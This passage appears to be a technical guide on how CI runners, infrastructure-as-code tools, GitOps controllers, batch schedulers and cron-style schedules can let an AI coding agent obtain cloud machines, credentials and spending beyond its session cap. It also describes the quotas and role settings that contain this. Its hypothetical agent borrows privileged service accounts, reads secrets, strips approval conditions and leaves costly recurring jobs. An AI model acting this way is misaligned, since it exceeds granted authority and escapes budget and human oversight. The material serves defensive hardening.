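In all four cases the machines appear only after an apply, but a plan can also be harmful because it starts other programs, and the configuration determines which ones. Many teams have their runner plan every pull request so that reviewers can see its effects. HashiCorp's automation tutorial supports this practice on the grounds that planning checks a configuration without affecting real infrastructure. That is true of Terraform's own calculations, but not necessarily of the programs a plan starts.

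A pull request that adds a provider can bring a new program onto the runner, because Terraform needs providers during the plan to read existing resources. Data sources look up values for use elsewhere in the configuration, and the `external` data source does so by running a program on the runner. HashiCorp explains in an old version of its documentation that this program receives all the environment variables visible to Terraform and runs again each time Terraform refreshes the state. The program's author is supposed to avoid observable side effects, but Terraform does not confine the program to reading.

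Suppose the team's configuration uses an external data source to run a script that finds the newest machine image. To confirm that the image starts, the agent extends the script to launch a test machine. When the agent opens a pull request, the runner's plan runs the script, which launches the machine with the runner's role before anyone has approved or merged the change. The machine does not appear in the plan's list of changes or in the state file, so Terraform will not delete it later.

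Terraform's plan and apply operations "can execute arbitrary code", according to HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform security model*, and both have access to all of the workspace's variables, configuration and state. HashiCorp therefore treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to write for security purposes. Separating these permissions protects against accidental runs but not against a malicious user. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it in the web interface, but code in a plan can still read it.

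HCP Terraform also trusts the files in a connected repository. A commit automatically queues a plan, and a pull request starts a speculative plan, which nobody can apply. HCP Terraform does not check who made the commit or whether that person or program should be able to start a run. HashiCorp places malicious contributions outside the product's threat model and tells customers to restrict access to the repository. Administrators can turn speculative plans off, and HCP Terraform never starts them automatically for pull requests from forks. Like GitHub's fork rules, the fork restriction does not cover an agent that works on a branch of the team's own repository.

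Atlantis plans pull requests automatically unless an administrator turns this off. Atlantis' *Security* similarly warns that approvals before `terraform apply` "are not enough" if malicious pull requests are a concern. It suggests installing approved providers in advance and blocking outbound network access, running an internal provider registry, or checking the pull request before the plan. The check could look for forbidden providers and data sources, or require a person's approval.

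These suggestions mainly address stolen credentials. Blocking network access makes it harder to send a key elsewhere, but the runner still has to reach the cloud API, and a script on the runner needs only that connection to launch a machine with the key. A check before the plan is more useful here, provided it covers the scripts a data source calls as well as the Terraform files.

Separate credentials for the two phases address the problem more directly. HCP Terraform can use one role for plans and another for applies, and HashiCorp mentions that the planning role can be read-only. With a read-only role, the script's attempt to launch a machine would fail. If the team sets no planning role, HCP Terraform uses the general role for both phases. Even with read-only cloud access, code in the plan can read the state file, which may contain database passwords. According to HashiCorp's tutorial,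 anyone who can submit a pull request can also discover secrets passed to Terraform as variables.

A runner that plans every pull request with its full role therefore lends that role to anyone who can open one, including the agent.

### What starts an apply, and whose identity performs it

An apply doesn't always follow a merge, and Terraform is not the only tool that performs one. The table compares common arrangements.

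| Arrangement | What starts the apply | Identity that performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic apply on merge | A merge into the main branch | The runner's cloud role |
| Atlantis | A comment on the pull request | The credentials on the Atlantis server |
| CloudFormation, by default | A call to CloudFormation | The caller's own identity |
| CloudFormation with a service role | A call to CloudFormation | The stack's service role |
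| Argo CD with automated sync | A commit to the tracked branch | Argo CD's service account |
| Flux | A commit to the tracked branch | The Flux controllers' service account, or one that the team names |

If the runner applies changes automatically on merge, what the agent can change depends on who can merge. The runner uses the same role for every commit, and HCP Terraform's user accounts are separate from the code host's. The cloud account's logs would therefore show the runner's role as the creator of the 198 machines, and finding the agent's part would mean tracing the run back to the commit.

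**Atlantis** is designed to let people change infrastructure without having cloud credentials. Its *Introduction* lists as a benefit that a company can let anyone open a Terraform pull request without giving those credentials to all its engineers. When somebody comments `atlantis apply` on the pull request, the server runs the apply with its own credentials and posts the output.

Atlantis applies the change before the pull request is merged, and can merge it automatically afterwards. A rule that protects only the main branch therefore takes effect too late to stop the apply, unless the team makes the apply depend on that rule. Atlantis' *Command Requirements* describes the conditions a team can set for an apply, none of which are set by default. Anyone who can comment on a pull request that meets the team's conditions can start the apply. With the default settings, an agent that can open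 a pull request and comment on it could create the 200 machines from its own unmerged branch.

The `approved` condition requires approval from at least one user other than the author. On GitHub, any user with read access can give it, so a second agent with its own account might satisfy it. The `mergeable` condition is stronger if the team has set up branch protection, because the pull request must also pass those rules, such as a review by the code's designated owners. GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments* shows a configuration that requires both.

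An administrator can set Atlantis's apply conditions on the server or allow each repository to set its own in a file named `atlantis.yaml`. Atlantis reads that file from the pull request's branch, not from main. If the server allows repositories to override the conditions, an agent can remove them in the same pull request that raises the machine count.

**CloudFormation** is the infrastructure-as-code service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It reads a template file and creates a stack, a group of resources that it manages together. By default, it uses temporary credentials derived from the caller's, according to AWS's *CloudFormation service role*. A caller without permission to create virtual machines can't create them through a template, so CloudFormation is not a confused deputy in this mode.

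A team can instead assign the stack a service role, which CloudFormation uses for every operation on that stack. AWS's *Configuring least-privilege permissions to use CloudFormation* recommends this to standardise how people create resources. The role deliberately gives CloudFormation, the deputy, rights that its callers lack. Users have no direct permission to create machines, so they must go through CloudFormation.

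AWS uses a permission called `iam:PassRole` to control who may set this up. It specifies which roles a person or program may pass to an AWS service. AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* advises administrators to let users pass only approved roles, and to configure each role so that only CloudFormation can assume it. PassRole addresses part of Hardy's problem because AWS checks whether the caller may have the service use the role, a check that Tymshare lacked.

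But AWS makes this check only when somebody attaches the role. After that, anyone with permission to operate on the stack uses its role, even without PassRole. AWS warns that this can "unintentionally escalate a user's permissions", and nobody can remove the role from an existing stack. Suppose an administrator creates a stack with a broad service role and a parameter for the number of machines. An agent whose only permission is to update this stack can raise the parameter from 2 to 200, and AWS will use the role to create the machines. Unlike the agent in the container, this one needs an AWS identity, but that identity doesn't need permission to create machines.

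**GitOps controllers**, such as Argo CD and Flux, are programs that keep a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that runs containers) in line with files in a Git repository. With Argo CD's automated sync, a commit to the tracked branch is enough to change the cluster. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* gives a default sync interval of three minutes and notes that pipelines no longer need access to Argo CD's API, because they can push a commit instead. This removes a credential from the pipeline, but it also turns write access to the repository into permission to deploy.

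The controller often has very wide rights. Argo CD's *Security* documentation describes a default role equivalent to cluster administrator, although the people running Argo CD can narrow its write access. If Argo CD is installed through the Argo CD Operator, a separate tool for managing it, the controller starts with administrator rights only in its own namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) and read access elsewhere.

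Argo CD's *Application Sync using impersonation* explains why the rights tend to grow. If one of ten applications needs administrator rights, Argo CD itself must have them, and by default it syncs the other nine with the same rights. Argo CD can restrict what each application may deploy, but its developers consider these restrictions insufficient for separating teams that don't trust each other. Since version 3.5.0, a beta feature, off by default, lets Argo CD sync each application under a less privileged service account. An administrator who turns it on can also let Argo CD fall back to the controller's own account for applications that match no other account. This helps during a migration but restores the wide rights for those applications.

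Flux has a similar default. According to Flux's *Security Documentation*, only the two controllers that manage resources in the cluster run under a service account with the `cluster-admin` role. The Flux documentation calls this default convenient where all users are trusted. Flux "acts as a proxy between users and the Kubernetes API", which is roughly what a deputy does. For clusters that several teams share, an administrator can have Flux act under each team's own service account, or under an account without permissions if a team names none. An agent's commit can then change only what that team's account allows.

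In a cluster, the equivalent of the changed count is a line that raises `replicas`, the number of copies of a program, from 2 to 200. If someone lowers the number by hand and Argo CD's optional self-healing is enabled, Argo CD restores the repository's version, by default after five seconds. Argo CD also cannot roll an application back while automated sync is on, so someone has to commit a fix or turn sync off first. Kubernetes tries to fit the 200 copies onto the machines it already has. More machines are added only if the cluster can request them from the cloud provider, which it does with another service account.

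## How workflow engines and batch schedulers obtain resources for submitted jobs

An agent that can submit jobs to a scheduler can obtain machines without making a commit. Each job specifies the command to run and how much processing power and memory it needs. How far this extends the agent's effective authority depends on whose identity the job runs under and who creates more machines if there are too few.

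Suppose the agent in the container is looking for the best settings for the shop's delivery forecast. Testing them on its own four vCPUs would take days, so it submits an array job, a single submission that runs the same command many times with different inputs. The array has 500 tasks at 8 vCPUs each, or 4,000 vCPUs, a thousand times what the container has. At an illustrative $0.05 per vCPU per hour, the array costs $200 an hour while all its tasks are running, so it spends the agent's $20 session cap every six minutes.

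### Kubernetes Jobs

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, groups of one or more containers on the same machine. A Job is an object that has Kubernetes create pods and run them until they finish. A CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule. To run its 500 tasks at once, the agent creates a Job with completions and parallelism both set to 500. Administrators can grant permission to create Jobs in a single namespace, so the agent might be allowed to create them only in `experiments`.

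Each pod runs as a service account of its namespace rather than as the agent, and whoever writes the pod's specification chooses the account. If the specification names none, Kubernetes uses the namespace's default account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* states that anyone who can create workloads in a namespace implicitly has the API access of every service account in it. Kubernetes' standard permissions include no counterpart to AWS's PassRole check.

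For example, `experiments` might also contain an account named `release-bot`, which can update the programs running in production. The agent has no permission to update them, but if its Job names `release-bot`, the code in the pods can use that account's rights. Kubernetes is then a confused deputy, unless the team meant to let everyone who runs experiments change production.

An agent that can create Jobs in a namespace can also get at the namespace's secrets, even if an administrator has denied it permission to read them directly. The agent writes both the pod's specification, which can mount a secret as a file, and the command that runs inside the pod, which can read that file.

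The Kubernetes documentation advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak and using separate namespaces for different levels of trust. An agent should therefore have its own namespace, without other programs' secrets or service accounts. Administrators can also configure a service account so that Kubernetes doesn't automatically place its tokens in pods. This helps prevent accidental exposure, but it doesn't stop a caller who writes the pod's specification, because the pod's own setting overrides the service account's.

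A separate namespace is not enough if the agent can create privileged pods, which have wide access to the machine they run on. A job could use that access to take over the machine and possibly gain further rights in the cluster. For callers an administrator does not fully trust, Kubernetes recommends enforcing either Baseline or Restricted, its two stricter Pod Security Standards.

### From a pending pod to a new machine

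Suppose the cluster has room for only 12 of the 500 tasks. If the cluster has an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes machines, the rest of the Job proceeds as follows:

1. Kubernetes creates the 500 pods and places 12 of them on existing machines. The other 488 stay pending.
2. The autoscaler finds the pending pods and calculates which additional machines would hold them.
3. The autoscaler calls the cloud provider's API with its own credentials and creates those machines.
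4. The machines join the cluster as nodes, and Kubernetes places the waiting pods on them.

Neither the agent nor the service account in the pods needs any cloud permission to make the autoscaler add machines. On AWS, an administrator links the autoscaler's own service account to a cloud role. The example in AWS's *How do I troubleshoot issues when setting up Cluster Autoscaler* gives that role the permission `autoscaling:SetDesiredCapacity`, which changes the number of machines in a group. The autoscaler uses this permission for every pending pod it can accommodate, whoever created it. Moving the agent into its own namespace doesn't change this, because a cluster's namespaces normally share one autoscaler.

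The autoscaler also relies on the agent's requests to determine how much capacity the tasks need. According to Kubernetes' *Node Autoscaling*, autoscalers size new machines by what pods request and do not directly consider what they use. If each task requests eight vCPUs but uses only one, the autoscaler still provides all eight. It also uses requests to decide which machines to remove, so an idle task can keep its machine running.

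The purchased capacity can exceed what the tasks request. Kubernetes and its supporting programs use a little of each 64-vCPU machine, which leaves room for seven 8-vCPU tasks instead of eight. The 488 pending tasks therefore need 70 machines with a total of 4,480 vCPUs, although they request only 3,904.

The Kubernetes project sponsors two autoscalers. Cluster Autoscaler adds machines to groups that an administrator has already configured. Karpenter creates individual machines and chooses their types, within constraints that the administrator sets in a NodePool configuration. Karpenter's *NodePools* page recommends setting at least some of these constraints, because leaving them all out allows every machine type the cloud provider supports.

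Karpenter's documentation also shows how to reserve a NodePool of expensive GPU machines with a taint, which keeps pods off a machine unless their specification contains a matching toleration. The agent writes the specification, so if it decides its benchmark would run faster on GPUs, it can add the toleration in a few lines. The taint stops jobs from landing on GPU machines by accident, but it does not control who may use them.

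### Argo Workflows

Argo Workflows is a workflow engine that runs each step as a pod on Kubernetes. When an agent submits a workflow, Argo's controller creates the pods using the controller's own permissions. Denying the agent permission to create pods or Jobs therefore does not stop it from running pods if it can still create workflows.

Argo Workflows' *Workflow RBAC* explains that all the pods in a workflow run as the service account named in the workflow, or as the namespace's default account if it names none. Argo Workflows doesn't restrict which of the namespace's accounts a workflow can name. These accounts tend to be powerful, because a workflow that deploys something needs an account with permission to create it.

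Argo's developers advise against using the default account in production, because it is shared and may gain permissions that some workflows should not have. Suppose a colleague's workflow needs to create databases, and the colleague grants that permission to the default account. Every workflow in the namespace that doesn't specify an account can then create databases, including those the agent submitted much earlier for other purposes.

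The cluster's autoscaler supplies the machines, as it does for a Job. If the agent writes its 500 tasks as parallel steps of a single workflow, Argo creates 500 pods and the autoscaler responds in the same way.

### Apache Airflow

Apache Airflow is a workflow engine whose workflows are Python programs, called Dags. An agent becomes a Dag author if it can change the files from which Airflow loads Dags, often by merging changes into a repository. According to Apache Airflow's *Airflow Security Model*, Airflow does not check or sandbox this code, so Dag authors can run any code on the workers, the machines or processes that carry out tasks.

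How much damage a task can do to its surroundings depends on the executor, the component that starts tasks:

- With the Local Executor, tasks run on the scheduler's own machine and can interfere with the whole installation, including its configuration.
- With the Celery Executor, tasks run on standing worker machines and can influence other tasks on the same worker.
- With the Kubernetes Executor, each task runs in its own pod, so Kubernetes isolates the tasks from one another.

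Running Airflow tasks in separate pods does not isolate their credentials. Airflow stores passwords and keys for outside systems in "connections", which tasks fetch through an internal API. The token a task uses for this API is not limited to its own Dag, so a task in the agent's forecasting Dag could read the connection that a finance Dag uses for the data warehouse, or start the finance Dag. An experimental Airflow feature for separating teams does not yet guarantee isolation between their tasks.

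Apache Airflow's developers consider it intended behaviour that Dag authors can run arbitrary code, because they treat Dag authors as trusted users. If someone reports this as a problem, the developers regard the report as restating a documented capability. Trusting Dag authors was reasonable when they were a company's data engineers, but it is harder to defend for an agent that is open to prompt injection. The developers leave the remedy to whoever runs the installation. They suggest mandatory review of Dag files and automated checks for suspicious code, but Airflow enforces neither.

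Review also has to happen before Airflow loads the file, because Airflow runs the file's Python code to find out what the Dag contains, even if nobody has started the workflow. The code runs in the Dag File Processor, which holds credentials for Airflow's own database. Its safeguards prevent accidental access to those credentials but don't stop a determined Dag author. A Terraform plan carries the same risk of running code before review.

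An agent that cannot write Dags may still be able to start one. Airflow can run a Dag whenever other work produces a particular asset, such as a refreshed table. The permission to trigger Dags covers only manual starts, so a caller without it can start the Dag by producing the asset. This works only if the Dag's author set the Dag to run on that asset, and Airflow treats that as authorization for anyone who can produce the asset, including an agent the team added years later.

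With a fixed set of workers, Airflow creates no machines, and most of the 500 tasks wait. With the Kubernetes Executor, the tasks become pods and the autoscaler can add machines for them. A Dag author can also change the pod's specification, for instance to request 8 vCPUs. A task can also use a stored connection to submit work to another system, such as AWS Batch, in which case Airflow's own capacity no longer limits the number of machines.

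### AWS Batch

AWS Batch runs jobs in containers and manages the machines they run on. Each job refers to a job definition, a template that an administrator or developer has registered. AWS's *Job definitions* lists what the template can specify, including the container image, the command, the number of vCPUs and the cloud role the job uses.

This job role determines the identity of the code. The container can assume it to call other AWS services, whoever submitted the job. (A separate execution role is for Batch itself, and AWS requires one for jobs on Fargate, its service for running containers without managing machines.)

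However, the submitter can change much of the template. AWS's *submit-job* has documented options for replacing the command, adding environment variables and raising the number of vCPUs, but its container overrides include no option for replacing the job role. An agent can therefore run its own command under the role of any job definition it may use, though it can't pick a role freely the way it can pick a service account in Kubernetes.

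Suppose the team has a definition named `nightly-report`, whose job role can read customer records. If the agent may submit jobs with that definition, it can replace the report's command with one that reads the records for its own purposes. The team can avoid this by limiting the agent to a definition whose role has only the rights an experiment needs.

The agent needs only one call to submit the array of 500 tasks. According to AWS's *Array jobs*, a single submission spawns the child jobs, which may run at the same time on different machines. An array can have between 2 and 10,000 child jobs, so at 8 vCPUs each, the largest array would request 80,000 vCPUs.

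If the jobs go to a managed compute environment, AWS Batch creates the machines that run them. AWS's *Managed compute environments* explains that Batch manages the capacity and machine types in such an environment. To create the machines, Batch uses a predefined role named AWSServiceRoleForBatch. AWS lets only Batch assume this role, so neither the agent nor its jobs can use it directly.

The role's policy, AWS's *BatchServiceRolePolicy*, lets Batch start machines only if it labels them with its own tag, and terminate only machines that carry the tag. A faulty job submission therefore can't cause Batch to shut down the team's web servers. But the policy doesn't limit how many machines Batch may start, and customers can't edit the role's permissions to add a limit. The limit is the compute environment's `maxvCpus` setting.

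### Slurm

Slurm is a scheduler common on shared clusters at universities and research laboratories. It runs each job as the Unix user who submitted it, so the job can read and write only the files that user can. Slurm also assigns the job to an account, meaning a project or group with its own limits and usage record. The submitter can choose only accounts that an administrator has given them access to.

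Slurm starts each job with the privileges of the user who submitted it, so it is not a confused deputy with respect to identity. This helps only if the agent has its own user account. If the agent works under a developer's login, its jobs can reach all of that developer's files, and the records attribute the jobs to the developer. A web portal that submits everyone's jobs as one shared user removes the distinction between users before the jobs reach Slurm.

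On a cluster with a fixed number of machines, the 500 tasks run as machines become free. Other users wait longer, and the project has less of its allocation left.

Cloud bursting changes that. The term means adding cloud machines when a cluster has too few of its own. SchedMD's *Slurm Power Saving Guide*, from the company that develops Slurm, shows how it reuses a feature for switching off idle machines. Slurm treats a cloud machine that doesn't exist yet as a node that is powered down:

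1. An administrator lists the possible cloud nodes in Slurm's configuration and supplies a script, the ResumeProgram, that can start them.
2. The agent submits its array, and Slurm allocates some of the tasks to nodes that are powered down.
3. Slurm's controller, the central program that manages the cluster, runs the ResumeProgram and passes it the names of those nodes.
4. The ResumeProgram creates the machines through the cloud provider's API.
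5. The machines register with Slurm, and the tasks start on them under the agent's user.

The script in the fourth step runs on the controller as Slurm's administrative user, with whatever cloud credentials that user has, so the agent's user needs none. Slurm still runs the job's code under the agent's identity, but the controller buys the machines under its own identity, so the system again has a deputy, the controller.

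Slurm can give the script a file that matches the new nodes to job numbers, which the script could use to look up each job's user and account before spending money. SchedMD's example script doesn't do this lookup and starts every node on the list. Many sites don't write the script themselves. AWS's *Slurm guide for multiple queue mode* describes AWS ParallelCluster, a cluster-building tool that relies on the same mechanism.

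SchedMD's sample configuration has 128 local nodes and 128 possible cloud nodes, each with 8 CPUs in Slurm's count. If the cluster is idle and memory is not a constraint, each of the agent's tasks fills one node. Slurm uses the local nodes first, so 128 tasks run there, another 128 cause the controller to create all 128 cloud nodes, and 244 wait. Slurm's default limit of 300 node starts a minute would not noticeably slow this down. The array obtains 1,024 cloud vCPUs, and would have obtained all 4,000 if the administrator had listed 500 cloud nodes.

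### Settings that would stop the 500 tasks

In Kubernetes, an administrator can attach a ResourceQuota to the agent's namespace. If the quota limits total CPU requests to 64 vCPUs and the agent submits a Job of 500 pods that request 8 vCPUs each, Kubernetes accepts the Job but creates only eight pods at a time. The autoscaler adds no machines for the other 492 because those pods don't exist yet. The quota has to limit CPU as well as the number of objects, because a limit of 100 pods alone would still let the agent run 100 pods of 8 vCPUs each, or request more for each one.

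The autoscaler's limits apply later. In Google Cloud's version, an administrator sets a minimum and maximum size for each pool of machines. Karpenter's limit on a NodePool's total CPU is optional, and without one only the cloud provider's quotas apply. Karpenter's documentation warns that the limit can be exceeded during rapid growth, because Karpenter starts many machines in parallel and the count lags behind. Five hundred pods arriving together would cause such growth, so the limit should be somewhat below what the team can afford.

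If only the autoscaler's limit is set, the agent's pods can also use up the whole allowance and leave a production service's pods pending. A ResourceQuota on the agent's namespace avoids this by limiting the agent before its pods compete with anyone else's. The autoscaler's limit is still worth having because it also covers mistakes that don't come from a job. For example, Karpenter's documentation describes an incomplete NodePool configuration that makes Karpenter keep adding machines for a pod it never manages to place.

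Argo and Airflow have their own limits, but these apply to the number of workflows, pods or tasks, not to total vCPUs. Argo's controller can restrict how many workflows run at once, but the agent's 500 tasks are a single workflow. Argo can also limit parallel pods within a workflow, but the agent can set that limit itself. Airflow's `parallelism` setting restricts the number of running tasks. A value of 32 would hold the agent's array to 256 vCPUs, but it would also allow 32 tasks of 64 vCPUs each, or 2,048 vCPUs in total. If the tasks run on Kubernetes, a ResourceQuota on their namespace is more reliable.

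AWS Batch is stricter than Karpenter in that it requires a `maxvCpus` setting for each managed compute environment. According to AWS's *ComputeResource*, Batch may exceed this value with some methods of choosing machines, but never by more than one machine. With `maxvCpus` at 256, 32 tasks run and 468 wait in the queue. Each environment has its own maximum, so an agent that can submit to several has the sum of their maximums available. For one newer type of environment, AWS's *Compute environments on Amazon ECS Managed Instances* notes that Batch counts the vCPUs that jobs request instead of those on the machines, so the machines may have more vCPUs than the limit.

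In Slurm, an administrator can limit how many CPUs an account or a quality of service (QOS) can use at once. A QOS is a named set of limits and priorities that applies to a job. A limit of 64 CPUs would hold the array to eight tasks at a time across local and cloud nodes combined. Slurm applies such limits only if the administrator has turned on enforcement. The list of cloud nodes also sets a limit, but all users share it.

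Most of these settings limit how fast the agent spends money, but not the total. If each task takes an hour, the 500 tasks need 4,000 vCPU-hours, which cost $200. With a ceiling of 256 vCPUs, the tasks cost at most $12.80 an hour and take 16 hours, but the total is still about $200. The slower pace gives somebody time to notice and cancel the array, although the agent's two-hour session will end long before the array finishes.

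An administrator can also limit a Slurm account's accumulated use by giving it a budget of CPU-minutes. Once the account's jobs have used up the budget, Slurm ends the running ones and starts no more. At the example's price, a budget of 24,000 CPU-minutes would cap the agent's scheduled work at $20, the same as its session. Many sites gradually reduce the recorded use over time, so the budget renews.

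These limits don't constrain an agent that can change them. Teams that manage a cluster through Argo CD or Flux often keep its quotas and NodePools in the same repository as everything else, and other teams set `maxvCpus` in a Terraform file. An agent that can get a commit applied there can raise the limit and then submit the array.

| System | Identity under which the job runs | What creates the machines | Setting that would stop the 4,000 vCPUs |
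|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes Jobs | Any service account in the namespace that the submitter names | The autoscaler, with its own cloud role | ResourceQuota on CPU requests, backed by the autoscaler's maximum |
| Argo Workflows | Any service account in the namespace that the workflow names | The autoscaler, with its own cloud role | ResourceQuota on the workflow's namespace |
| Apache Airflow | The worker's identity, plus the stored connections | Nothing with fixed workers; the autoscaler with the Kubernetes Executor | The number of workers, or a ResourceQuota on the tasks' namespace |
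| AWS Batch | The job role in the job definition | Batch, with its predefined service role | `maxvCpus` on each compute environment |
| Slurm, fixed cluster | The submitting user | Nothing; tasks wait for free machines | CPU limit on the account or QOS |
| Slurm with cloud bursting | The submitting user | The controller's ResumeProgram, with the controller's cloud credentials | CPU limit on the account or QOS, backed by the list of cloud nodes |

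## Scheduled workflows and cron jobs that outlast the agent's session

A batch of submitted jobs can outlive the agent's session, but it ends when the last job finishes. If a repository or cluster contains a schedule, such as an instruction to run something every hour, the deputy that reads it keeps starting runs under its own identity until somebody removes the schedule.

The session cap only stops the agent's container after two hours or $20, so it doesn't prevent this. Writing a schedule takes the agent a few seconds and costs almost nothing, and nearly all the runs start after the container has stopped.

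### An hourly job that stays under the cap

Say the shop's checkout is sometimes slow, and the agent adds an hourly load test to find out when. Each test uses 8 machines for half an hour at $4 per machine-hour:

- One run costs 8 × 0.5 × $4 = $16.
- One day has 24 runs and costs $384.
- Thirty days have 720 runs and cost $11,520.

About two of the 720 runs start during the agent's session. Even a cap that included the cost of the machines wouldn't help if it applied to each run separately, because each run's $16 is below the $20 cap. The figures also depend on every run deleting its machines at the end, because any left behind continue to add charges.

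### GitHub's schedule trigger

On GitHub Actions, a schedule is a few lines in a workflow file:

```
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 * * * *"
```

The name comes from cron, the standard Unix program for timed jobs. The five fields give the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week, so this line means minute 0 of every hour. GitHub starts scheduled workflows only from the default branch. The agent can commit these lines to agent/fix-tests, but they have no effect until somebody merges them into main, so the schedule has to pass whatever review main requires.

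Once merged, the schedule runs on main, so its job can assume the cloud role even under the tight trust condition, unless the job names an environment. GitHub uses the latest commit on main for every run. If a later merge raises the number of machines in the load-test script from 8 to 80, each run costs $160 from then on, even though nobody has changed the schedule.

The shortest interval GitHub allows is five minutes. Replacing the `0` in the cron line with `*/5` would produce 288 runs a day and raise the daily cost from $384 to $4,608. Both totals may be slightly lower in practice, because GitHub delays scheduled runs when it is busy, especially at the start of an hour, and may drop some.

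GitHub attributes each scheduled run to a user, called the actor, who may have had nothing to do with the schedule. For example, a user who changes the repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows. If a schedule has been deactivated, a user with write access can reactivate it by committing a new cron line, which also makes that user the actor. Notifications go to whoever last modified the cron line. If that was an agent with its own account, nobody may read them.

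Removing the actor from the organisation doesn't stop the runs, because GitHub checks only whether the actor's account is still active. A developer whose agent added the load test could leave the company, keep a personal GitHub account, and remain the actor for runs that the company pays for.

GitHub automatically disables schedules in public repositories after 60 days without repository activity. In the example, 60 days cost $23,040. A team that works on the shop every week would never reach 60 days of inactivity, and GitHub documents no equivalent rule for private repositories.

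### GitLab's scheduled pipelines

GitLab stores a pipeline schedule as a project setting rather than in a file. According to GitLab's *Scheduled pipelines*, anyone with at least the Developer role and a verified email address can create a schedule, choose its branch and set variables for its runs. If the branch is protected, the creator also needs permission to merge into it. An agent with this role and access to GitLab's API could therefore schedule a pipeline on its own unprotected branch, and the schedule would not appear in any merge request.

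GitLab runs a scheduled pipeline with the permissions of the schedule's owner, who is initially its creator. If an administrator blocks the owner, or the owner is removed from the project, the schedule may become inactive. Removing the agent's account is therefore more likely to stop a forgotten schedule on GitLab than on GitHub.

A maintainer can reactivate the schedule by taking ownership of it, but the pipeline then runs with the maintainer's permissions. If it still uses the agent's branch, the agent's code runs with permissions the agent never had. A maintainer can therefore create a confused deputy just by trying to repair a broken schedule. Starting the schedule by hand has the same effect for one run, because GitLab uses the permissions of the person who starts it.

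### Kubernetes CronJobs

An agent that can create CronJobs in its namespace can schedule Jobs without a merge. It can choose their service account in the CronJob's Job template, just as it can for a single Job.

Kubernetes' *CronJob* describes three policies for a run that comes due before the previous one has finished. `Allow`, the default, lets both run. If the load test takes five hours instead of half an hour, five runs overlap, occupy 40 machines and cost $3,840 a day. `Forbid` skips the new run, and `Replace` cancels the old one. Both limit the schedule to 8 machines, or at most $768 a day, although under `Replace` a five-hour test would never finish. The policy applies only within a single CronJob, so if an agent creates a second one, jobs from the two can still run at the same time.

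Suspending a CronJob prevents new Jobs but does not stop running ones. Runs that come due during the suspension count as missed. If the CronJob has no starting deadline, Kubernetes schedules missed Jobs immediately when somebody lifts the suspension, so deleting a schedule that nobody needs is safer than suspending it.

A CronJob has no end date. *CronJobSpec*, a list of the object's fields on Manifests.io, includes no field for one, and the cron format has no field for a year. The starting deadline limits only how late a run may start, and later runs remain scheduled. By default, Kubernetes keeps only the last three successful Jobs and the last failed one, so after a month the cluster would hold at most four of the load test's 720 Jobs.

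### Airflow schedules

Apache Airflow supports an optional end date for each Dag, and Astronomer, a company that sells hosted Airflow, lists the default as none. A Dag with a schedule and no end date therefore keeps running. The Dag's author sets both in the same file, so an agent that can write the Dag can also omit or change the end date.

Airflow can also run a schedule for past dates through a backfill, which creates one run for each interval in a chosen period. Backfilling 30 days of the hourly test would create all 720 runs without a month's wait and cost $11,520.

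### Schedules in agent products

Agent products now offer their own schedules. These usually start a new agent session with a saved prompt, and that session can send requests to the same deputies as the first.

Scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run only while their session is open, although a session moved to the background stays open without a terminal. Recurring tasks delete themselves after seven days, which Anthropic says "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". If the load test depended on such a task, it would stop after about 168 runs and $2,688 of spending, which is more than 130 times the session cap.

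Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks, which are in research preview, run on Anthropic's machines even when the user's computer is off. Anthropic rejects custom schedules that run more than once an hour. One-off tasks turn off after they run, but the documentation gives no expiry for recurring ones. Commits and pull requests from these runs carry the user's GitHub identity, so a repository's history may not distinguish them from the user's own work.

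Each cloud run is normally a new session. If the example's $20 cap applied to each session, an hourly task could spend $480 a day without exceeding it. Usage from all runs counts toward the user's subscription limit. Once that limit is reached, Anthropic rejects further runs until it resets, unless the user or organisation has turned on paid extra usage. The subscription limit covers the agent's own usage, but not the cost of machines that a pipeline creates for it.

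GitHub Agentic Workflows, which is in public preview, runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. A user writes the instructions in Markdown, compiles them into an ordinary workflow file, and commits both files to the default branch. GitHub's *Ephemerals* describes an optional `stop-after` setting, which prevents new runs after a set period, such as seven days, but lets current runs finish. Recompiling the file doesn't move the deadline unless the user explicitly asks.

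By default, GitHub limits each agentic run to 1,000 credits ($10), so an hourly workflow could use $240 a day. GitHub's draft *AI Credits Specification* (2026) adds a limit for each workflow, by default 5,000 credits ($50) in any 24 hours. This second limit applies to scheduled runs but not manual ones. Both limits count only the cost of the AI model, so neither would include the load test's $16.

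GitHub's *Cost Management* rates schedules as a low and predictable cost risk because they run at a fixed frequency, and pushes as a high one. That is reasonable for the model and pipeline costs it covers. But the load test also costs a predictable $384 a day, and that predictability helps only a team that knows the test exists.

| System | Where the schedule is stored | Identity behind the runs | End date |
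|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | Workflow file on the default branch | The job's token and any cloud role it obtains | None documented, apart from the 60-day rule for public repositories |
| GitLab | Project setting | The schedule's owner, plus any cloud role the job obtains | None documented |
| Kubernetes CronJob | Object in the cluster | Service account in the Job template | None |
| Apache Airflow | Dag file | The worker's identity, plus stored connections | Optional |
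| Claude Code, session tasks | The session | The session's own access | Seven days |
| Claude Code, cloud tasks | The user's Anthropic account | The user's connected accounts | None documented for recurring tasks |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Workflow file on the default branch | The job's token, read-only by default | Optional |

### Why an agent leaves a schedule behind

Some tasks, such as producing a nightly report, call for a schedule that continues after the agent's session. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a workflow in one of GitHub's own repositories that has an agent clean up one JavaScript file a day, "forever". That schedule is intentional, but the post doesn't establish that an agent created it. Even a wanted schedule can become too expensive or keep running after it is no longer needed.

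The agent might also add the load test to diagnose the slow checkout, fix the problem, and forget to remove the test. tianpan.co's *The Recurring Task Your Agent Scheduled With Nobody To Inherit* (2026) argues that this is more likely with agents than with employees. When an employee leaves, a manager or teammate inherits the work and may notice an orphaned job, whereas an agent's session may end seconds after it creates the schedule. The argument is plausible, but the article is commentary, not an incident report.

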